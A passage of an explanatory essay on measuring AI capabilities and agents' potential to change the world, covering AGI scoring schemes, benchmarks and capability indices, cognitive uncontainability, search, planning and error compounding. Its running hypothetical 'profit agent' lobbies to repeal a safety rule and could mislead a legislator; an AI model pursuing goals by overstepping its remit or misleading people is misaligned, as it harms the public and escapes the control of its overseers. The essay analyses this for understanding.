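| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

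Hendrycks and colleagues give scores on their website for only these two OpenAI models, and newer models have since overtaken both. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, such as the name of someone it met yesterday.

The score doesn't measure depth beyond the level of an educated adult. A system that proved theorems no mathematician could would get the same 10% for mathematics as GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that some systems with very large effects could arrive before AGI, such as an AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, or one that can carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids.

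They also warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90% overall but nothing for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they compare such a mind to an engine held back by its worst part. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned this point into a formula. The ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses completely, whereas the generalized mean has an adjustable exponent p:

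score = (average of sᵖ)^(1/p), where s stands for the score in each ability

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest abilities count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. For a system that scores 90 in one ability and 10 in another, the result is 50 at p = 1, 30 at p = 0 (where the formula becomes the geometric mean), and 18 at p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published total.

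A single zero would make every result for p ≤ 0 zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the final score depends partly on that number. Fourati also chooses the range of p. No single value of p can be right for an agent's potential for change, because the battery plan fails if any stage fails, while a protein designer needs only one skill.

Developers can sometimes work around a missing ability, and a workaround that is good enough for the job has the same effect on the world as the ability itself. Developers make up for poor memory by giving a model long records of its earlier work to read, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they create a brittle illusion of generality, which would break down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. By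 November 2026, though, the best public models could complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to the evaluation group METR.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a different set of ten faculties. They include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking). A system would get a percentile for each faculty, but the paper does not propose an overall score. Its example profiles are hypothetical because existing tests leave large gaps in areas such as metacognition and learning.

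These percentiles compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat 99% of them at chemistry and still be worse than most chemists. Morris and colleagues compare systems only with people who have the relevant skill, which is a better guide to whether a system could do something that specialists can't.

### How deep the best models go

Humanity's Last Exam tests AI models with 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. More than 1,000 experts contributed to it, and each question has a known answer that a quick internet search won't find. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the best model when the exam launched in early 2025, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. By 12 February 2026 the record was 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude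 Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. Using tools may explain part of the rise.

Live Science reports that human experts score around 90%, presumably each in their own field, since nobody is an expert in a hundred subjects. On this kind of question, the best models are knowledgeable in more subjects than any one person but, on average, still slightly less knowledgeable in each than the relevant specialist.

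Progress on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, surprised even optimists. The writer Benjamin Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, had predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September, as Todd recounts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The makers of Humanity's Last Exam forecast progress on their own test more accurately. At its launch they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the record was just short of that in February 2026.

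Results in other areas have been much less even, and researchers often describe AI capabilities as "jagged". *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites a safety report's finding that leading systems excel in difficult domains but still fail at some forms of counting, spatial reasoning and recovery from errors. Skills may also fail to transfer within what seems to be a single domain. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes how agents trained at one spatial scale fail at another. For example, an agent trained to stitch wounds would be no use for planning a city.

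Weaknesses do more damage when they are hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment with management consultants in which AI substantially improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. It argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users can't tell where it will fail. An agent working alone has the same problem, because it needs to know which steps of its plan to double-check.

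Gaps in the profile can be extreme but short-lived. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that leading models scored under 1% and people scored 100%. But on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% in 2025, and by April 2026 the *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 85%. A low score on a new test is therefore weak evidence that models will still lack the ability a year later.

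### Combining benchmarks into an index

Individual benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, so tracking progress over several years means joining many of them together. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method, item response theory, comes from the design of human exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how a version of it works for mathematics questions:

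chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, two to 88% and three to 95%. The ECI treats each benchmark as a single question and predicts the model's score on it.

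Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the results at once. Models that took different tests can then be compared, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to make the index comparable with the ECI. On the ECI, it puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155 (range 153 to 163) and Claude Opus 4.1 at 144 (range 142 to 150).

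One number can summarize many tests because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. The same is true of people, and psychologists call the common factor g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated "general intelligence" largely without reference to the psychological research on g. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that if models' abilities remain uneven across domains, there is no single dimension to track and no agreed way to combine the domains. It recommends tracking several kinds of capability separately.

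In April 2026, Epoch AI used four measures to test whether progress had sped up since 2023. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the mathematics index and METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that models can complete. On all three, two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast.

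The fourth measure, based on a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately improved their models in these areas, and computers can check the answers automatically, which makes training easier. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

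### Whether the points are equal

Saying that one model is twice as capable as another, or that progress is accelerating, requires a scale with meaningful units. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 90, but no existing measure of AI capability has units this consistent. On a mathematics test, going from 10% to 20% may take a little more algebra, while going from 80% to 90% may take a new way of thinking. Even if the steps were equal, they would measure skill at answering test questions, which is different from skill at using mathematics to design a bridge.

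An index doesn't solve this problem, because its intervals come from the logistic curve, which the researchers assume. Other S-shaped curves could fit the same results about as well and keep the models in nearly the same order, but space them differently. That spacing matters for claims about speed. If the best models of three successive years score 130, 140 and 150, progress looks steady. Changing the scores to 1, 2 and 4 preserves the ranking but makes progress look like it is accelerating, while changing them to 1, 3 and 4 makes it look like it is slowing down. Time horizons have real units, but a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable.

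Epoch's finding is stronger evidence of faster progress than a gradual upward curve would be, because smoothly stretching a scale can bend a straight line but can't produce a sudden change of slope when reasoning models arrive. A change in the tests could still produce one. Benchmark designers look for questions that separate the best current models, and many new tests of mathematics and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards. If these separate models more sharply than the older tests did, steady progress would look faster from then on. The discrimination term in the formula should correct for this, but only if results on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape. Similar changes in the tests could also have affected all three measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

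People already rely on such indices. In April 2026 The Aggregate Digest listed an "Anthropic ECI", with Claude Mythos Preview first at 159.2. Using an index is reasonable for questions that depend only on order, such as which model is ahead, or whether a new model has overtaken one that already caused concern. These questions don't require equal units, and neither do forecasts of a particular score, like Todd's for FrontierMath. It is a mistake, though, to read the slope of an index as the speed of AI progress in general, or the gap between two models as the difference in what they could do to the world. Tests on real work, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, come closer to measuring that difference.

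A rise in the index can add a lot or a little to an agent's potential, depending on which abilities improved. If a five-point gain came entirely from mathematics, the profit agent might design a slightly better battery but still fail to agree on terms with its suppliers. The same gain in negotiation might let it start to succeed at a project that used to fail nine times out of ten.

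## The range of outcomes an agent can conceive

An agent can aim only at outcomes that its world model can represent. If the profit agent's model treats tax law as fixed, the agent will look for deductions and never consider lobbying, even if it would be good at lobbying.

An agent that can conceive a wider range of outcomes is more powerful and harder to predict. Managers can't reliably set an upper limit on what the profit agent might do by listing the options they would consider in its place, because the agent may think of something that isn't on the list.

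### Options that people don't think of

*Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, roughly defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable if people can't consider all its possible strategies. This is usually because the agent is smarter than they are. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess at least as well as Deep Blue by making that move. But a less competent agent can also surprise people if it searches a part of the space of possible strategies that they find hard to handle. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things are examples of this.

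The problem also has to be "rich", which roughly means that more search keeps finding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because people can work out the whole game, and even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Guessing a random password isn't rich either, because a nearly correct guess gives no more hint of the answer than a wild one. The entry *rich domain* adds a second condition, that the domain's known rules don't let us easily prove some result impossible. It ranks domains from tic-tac-toe as a purely logical game, through chess and Go, up to the internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe against a person in a real room ranks above Go, because a player could bribe or distract the opponent. Similarly, someone who wants a password can phone an employee and ask for it.

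Tenth-century scholars trying to set limits on twentieth-century technology could have imagined faster horses and taller towers, but not radio, which depends on facts about electromagnetism that nobody then knew. Arbital uses a similar example to define *strong* uncontainability, where people wouldn't recognize the winning option even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner without an explanation of how it works.

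The thought experiment shows that a failure to imagine something is weak evidence that it is impossible. It doesn't show that a clever agent could have made the same progress without the thousand years, since much of the difference between the two periods came from experiments and accumulated tools as well as from thinking. People can also imagine outcomes that are impossible. Medieval alchemists hoped to make gold by heating and mixing cheaper metals, which no amount of intelligence would have achieved.

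### What wider search is worth

How much an agent gains by considering more options depends on how those options vary in value. Suppose the profit agent generates plans independently, and their values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of £1 million and a standard deviation of £1 million. About two-thirds of the plans are worth between nothing and £2 million. On average, the best of 10 plans is worth about £2.5 million, the best of 1,000 about £4.2 million, and the best of a million about £5.9 million.

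| Plans considered | Normal values, perfect judgment | Normal values, imperfect judgment | Very unequal values, perfect judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.0m | £1.0m | £1m |
| 10 | £2.5m | £1.8m | £5m |
| 1,000 | £4.2m | £2.6m | £35m |
| 1,000,000 | £5.9m | £3.4m | £210m |

If the values of plans are normally distributed, returns to search diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 plans to a million takes a thousand times as much search and adds about as much value as the first ten plans did. The last column, which gives geometric averages, assumes that the median plan is worth £1 million and that each standard deviation multiplies a plan's value by three, so a few plans are far better than the rest. Under that assumption, going from 1,000 plans to a million multiplies the result by six. Inventions and new businesses probably fit this assumption better, since most are worth little and a few are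 worth a great deal.

An agent that can't tell which plans are better gains nothing from considering more of them. If it picks at random, it gets £1 million on average. The third column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the agent's estimates and the true values, which halves the gain from search. Searching 1,000 plans with this judgment is worth about as much as searching a dozen with perfect judgment. The agent will also probably overestimate the plan it picks. If its estimates are as spread out as the true values and it takes them at face value, the plan it picks from 1,000 will appear to be worth £4.2 million on average but turn out to be worth £2.6 million.

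### Results that surprised mathematicians

Mathematics suits wide search because a computer can check finished proofs and the agent can discard those that fail. AI systems have recently found several mathematical results that experts didn't expect.

The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes about n³ multiplications, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that two-by-two matrices require all eight multiplications, then found a method that used seven (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, his method lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered it to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true value.

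In late 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two parts of the result. In October the model found a method with that exponent, and on 24 November OpenAI released its proof that no method can do better. The proof shows that any faster algorithm could repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate result limits how small such networks can become, so the faster algorithm can't exist. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians then noticed that a step in this argument also settles a problem from the 1970s, something OpenAI had missed.

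Mathematicians could easily have written down "9/4" as a possible answer, but they didn't know how to reach it. The October method was not strongly uncontainable, because people understood it quickly once they saw it. Rafael Pass and other researchers re-proved the result by their own arguments, and before the end of the month Shpilka (2026) had explained the method for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

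The November proof also shows how people can set limits on what an agent might achieve without imagining its options. According to Maier, it implies that any arithmetic method for multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices needs at least 2.8 million multiplications or divisions. The schoolbook method uses a billion. The limit holds for any agent, however intelligent, but few questions about companies or governments allow such a proof. An outcome can also be unexpected without having much effect on the world. The November result, for example, won't change practical computing, because it concerns how the number of operations grows for very large matrices.

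In geometry, Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For decades mathematicians widely believed that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, partly because nobody had found one that did. OpenAI reports that one of its models disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

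On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which is little enough that failing on ten problems for every success is not a great obstacle.

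OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a computer-checked proof, and without such checks a mistake can spread to all the work that builds on it.

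People also chose the 4,000 problems, so the release is strong evidence that a model can find unexpected ways to reach a stated goal, but much weaker evidence that it can think of goals nobody has stated.

### Ideas that are slow to test

In most fields, testing an idea takes months and costs money. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test for language model research in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas as written proposals.

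| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored better on every measure before execution and slightly worse on all of them afterward. With only 43 projects, the final differences could be due to chance, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores is statistically significant. Experts' initial scores were also poor predictors of the final ones, with only weak correlations in most cases.

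How the agent selected its ideas may explain part of the fall. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Picking the most impressive of thousands of untested ideas favours those that look better than they are, as with the profit agent's disappointing £4.2 million plan. The human experts presumably chose from far fewer ideas.

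Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, but newer models show a similar weakness. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers who weren't told the source rated AI proposals 20 points lower on expected success than human papers from 2026, but only 4 points lower on presentation. The comparison slightly favors the papers, because people had already tried the ideas in them and found them worth writing up. The reviewers also suspected that AI had written 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers, which may have affected their scores.

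*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave automated researchers the relevant literature and compared their ideas with those in the human papers. The automated researchers matched 24% of the checklist items about the research problem, and only 5% in each other category. These scores are hard to interpret, because an agent with excellent ideas that no human would have had would also score badly. Close agreement with humans doesn't guarantee quality either, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas in *IdeaTaste* but received the lowest ratings.

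If poor judgment holds AI ideas back, automatic testing should help. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns hundreds of AI-generated ideas into code, runs the experiments in parallel and uses the results to guide the next round of ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports its results on two problems in training language models. On one, the search raised a score from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the best human expert's 68.8%. On the other, it cut the time needed to train a model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human had got it down to 2.1. Testing helps an agent choose among the ideas it has, but that isn't enough if it never thinks of better ones.

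### Whether AI ideas cluster together

The calculation for the profit agent assumed that its plans were independent. If a thousand plans are variations on three themes, the agent has searched much less widely than it would have with a thousand independent plans.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They then asked nine language models to propose a new idea from the same earlier works. Connecting separate lines of research was the motivation for 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, compared with 12% of the human ones. People more often replaced a faulty part of an existing method, which accounted for 9% of human ideas and under 1% of those from the two models analysed in detail. Longer reasoning made the models'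 ideas less varied. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model proposed connecting lines of research 71% of the time with its reasoning mode on, compared with 50% with it off.

However, the human ideas came from thousands of research teams, while each model was a single source. One scientist asked for 11,683 ideas might also repeat themselves. But if a few models are to do the work of many scientists, the relevant comparison for an agent's potential is with the whole community.

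Combining different models may not widen the range of ideas much. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. For "Write a metaphor about time", they reported two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

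*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is too easy, since any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Even answers that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. Pairs from the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some clustering remains. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and changing the prompt alone made the models' answers more varied.

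*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result from a test closer to research, in which models read materials science papers and proposed hypotheses to extend them. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to 2.9 effectively distinct ones, and ten from ten different models amounted to 3.6. If we treat those figures as numbers of independent plans, the best of the ten would be 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 1.5.

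Developers can widen a search. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that keeps several pools of candidates, some generated with more randomness than others, and swaps candidates between them. This helped when the search had no advance information about how its hypotheses would be judged. With a fixed budget, however, each pool gets fewer tests.

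Clustering also makes an agent easier to anticipate. Managers could run the profit agent's model 50 times on the same problem to see its most common plans, but they would see few of the rare ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time, 80% used a river, while 23 other comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. A sample of 50 would probably miss most of those 23. If a few plans are worth far more than the rest, the most important plan could be a rare one that the sample misses.

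## Planning toward a goal and carrying the plan out

An agent that has thought of a valuable outcome must still decide which steps to take and in what order (planning), then carry them through to the end (execution). A sound plan for changing a law can fail because the agent sends its evidence to the wrong committee, and an agent that carefully executes a bad plan will also achieve little.

### The planning cycle

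A planning agent generates candidate plans, predicts their results with its world model, and chooses the plan whose predicted results best serve its goal. It then carries out that plan, observes what happens, and revises the plan if events differ from its predictions.

Suppose the profit agent's company makes home batteries, and a fire-safety rule bars people from installing them indoors. Cutting prices would certainly add £3 million to profit. Campaigning to repeal the rule would cost £2 million and have a 20% chance of adding £50 million, for an expected net gain of £8 million, so the agent chooses the campaign. An agent that aimed only to maximize this month's profit could make the same predictions and cut prices instead.

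The agent can find the campaign's first step by working backward from the result. Repeal requires a majority of legislators, and most of them follow the chair of the energy committee, who worries about fires. An independent safety test might reassure the chair. The test requires a laboratory contract and 200 sample batteries. The agent has the authority to arrange both, so it can start there, even though its goal specifies only profit.

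Working backward also saves effort. With 20 possible actions at each of six steps, there are 64 million possible sequences. If only two actions at each step would produce what the next step needs, just 64 sequences remain. But the agent has to know which actions those are, so an agent ignorant of politics would get stuck at the committee.

Now suppose the laboratory reports that several batteries caught fire. The agent, which has already spent £0.5 million, lowers its estimate of the campaign's chance of success to 5%. Spending the remaining £1.5 million would bring in £2.5 million on average, an expected gain of only £1 million, so cutting prices is now better. The agent might also think of a new plan, such as redesigning the battery and testing it again.

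To revise a plan, an agent has to use new information as well as receive it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes "state drift", in which an agent acts on an outdated fact even though the current one is in its context (the text the model is working from). Better search doesn't fix this, because the agent already has the information. The profit agent might have the laboratory's report in its context and still quote the old safety figures to the chair.

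### Six traits of goal-directed agents

Ngo breaks goal-directedness down into six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

| Trait | What the agent does | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model that predicts the world in detail but doesn't represent itself |
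| Planning | Considers many courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that only splits questions into parts and answers them in turn |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A system that follows a rule book whatever the results |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | A sales agent that cares only about today's orders |
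| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A team of AIs that compete with one another |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans when circumstances change | An agent that repeats a routine after it has stopped working |

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation app has a little consequentialism, since it changes its route to avoid traffic. Most animals have some self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence. Even an agent with all six traits might never seek power, for example if its goal were to remain under human control.

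Large-scale change can happen without anyone planning it. Ngo points out that no one strategized over centuries for humans to take over the planet. It happened as many individuals each invented a slightly better tool or explored slightly further.

Ngo argued in 2020 that goal-directedness wouldn't appear just because systems became more intelligent, since training has to select for it. A language model might learn to answer questions that no human could and still not pursue goals of its own. But goal-directed systems are more useful for broad tasks, which gives developers a reason to train for goal-directedness. They now do so with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

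The abilities behind goal-directed behaviour can also be split among several systems and people. A company's owners could supply the goal, a data service could report on the market, a language model could propose plans, and employees could carry them out. The company as a whole might then pursue profit over many years, even if the language model forgot each conversation once it ended. People already divide the work this way when they hire management consultants to plan for them, or when a doctor acts on the wishes of a patient in a coma.

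Splitting these abilities means the separate parts have to share information. For example, an employee who doesn't know why the company wants 200 batteries tested can't suggest a better test. But splitting them also gives people more chances to inspect a plan before anyone acts on it. A planner without goals of its own seems possible in principle, since people can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to rob it. It is less clear whether developers could train a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals.

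### Why long goals require a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any sufficiently general agent must learn a world model, whatever its design or training. This applies even to agents that learn directly which action suits each situation.

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and no dead ends. A goal is to reach one state or a series of states in order, such as obtaining the batteries, then testing them, then sending the results. The goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in the series and is unrelated to depth of skill within a domain. Goals can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or alerting an engineer.

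The agent's failure rate, δ, is relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 90% of the best possible agent's chance. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent would succeed at least 45% of the time.

Suppose an action has probability P of leading from one given state to another. Anyone who knows how the agent would act for each goal can calculate P with an error of at most

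√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In this method, one gives the agent either-or goals and observes which alternative it pursues. For example, one could ask the profit agent to make ten sales calls that lead either to at most three sales or to at least four. If it often pursued the less likely alternative, its failure rate would be too high, so its choice is evidence of how likely a sale is. Moving the dividing line narrows down the probability.

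For P = 0.5 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.24 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, and 0.07 if it can handle 101. With a failure rate of 0.9, an agent would need to handle goals of 901 steps to guarantee the same 0.07. So even an agent that usually fails at very long goals must contain a good model, as long as it succeeds often enough to meet the definition.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error for the 101-step agent with δ = 0.1 could be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent in general and still know very little about rare disasters. The guarantee doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, and Richens and colleagues prove that these agents don't need a world model.

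The proof assumes that the agent observes its environment completely and follows a deterministic policy, always making the same choice in the same circumstances. Both assumptions can fail, since companies can't see their rivals' plans and language models usually choose their words partly at random. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent with a partial view would need to learn. In their experiment, which used a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's requirement. The average error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n, so the method can work for agents that are competent only on average.

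If the theorem carries over to real environments, an agent can't reliably carry out long plans in a domain that it can't learn to predict. Where events are too chaotic to predict, it has to learn by trying things and waiting for the world to respond. But a good model is useful for goals other than the ones the agent learned it for. An agent that learned how supply chains work in order to cut costs could use the same knowledge to corner a market. The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, and an agent with an accurate model can still make mistakes in carrying out a plan.

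### How errors add up

If every step of a plan must succeed, even a small error rate per step can make a long plan likely to fail. When each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is pⁿ. With 99% success per step, a 100-step plan works 37% of the time, and with 99.9% it works 90% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
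|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The last column is ln 0.5 divided by ln p. Once an agent is fairly reliable, cutting its error rate tenfold lets it complete plans about ten times as long. On a test of single steps, though, the same improvement can look trivial, such as a rise from 99% to 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

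This arithmetic assumes that a single mistake ruins the plan. If an agent with 99% success per step notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Repairing half its mistakes would raise the chance to 61%.

How soon the agent notices its mistakes also matters. If it discovers them only at the end and then starts over, a 100-step plan takes an average of 273 steps. If it checks every step and repeats the ones that failed, the plan takes an average of 101, not counting the checks themselves. Many agents check their work before declaring a task complete, but *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this may reveal a problem only after a lot of wasted effort. Some mistakes, unlike a wrong calculation, also can't be fixed by redoing the step. For example, once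 a legislator has read a misleading safety report, the profit agent can't make them forget it.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving models the plan. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

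The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of each model's earlier answers. The more wrong answers they put in, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Increasing model size helped with long records but not with records full of errors. One explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text with many mistakes is likely to contain more.

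Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, while several large models that answered directly couldn't add more than six. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it would make about one mistake in every 10,000 steps.

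These models date from 2025, and a simple program could do the sums perfectly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how execution goes wrong than about what today's agents can do with tools.

### Whether failure rates stay constant

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's tests of mostly software tasks. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Each agent would then have a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. Doubling a task's length would square the agent's chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

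The model implies that agents are reliable only on fairly short tasks. An agent would have an 80% success rate on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For a 90% success rate, the tasks would have to be a seventh as long, for 99% a 70th, and for 99.9% a 700th. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks, which are about a quarter as long.

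As tasks got longer, people's success rates fell more slowly than they would have with a constant failure rate. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, compared with a predicted 6%. They may have been better at correcting mistakes, but a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that a reanalysis of METR's data had probably disproved the constant rate. The new analysis used a more flexible curve:

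chance of success = 0.5^((t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the task's length, and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table applies these estimates to an AI agent and a person who each complete half of all one-hour tasks.

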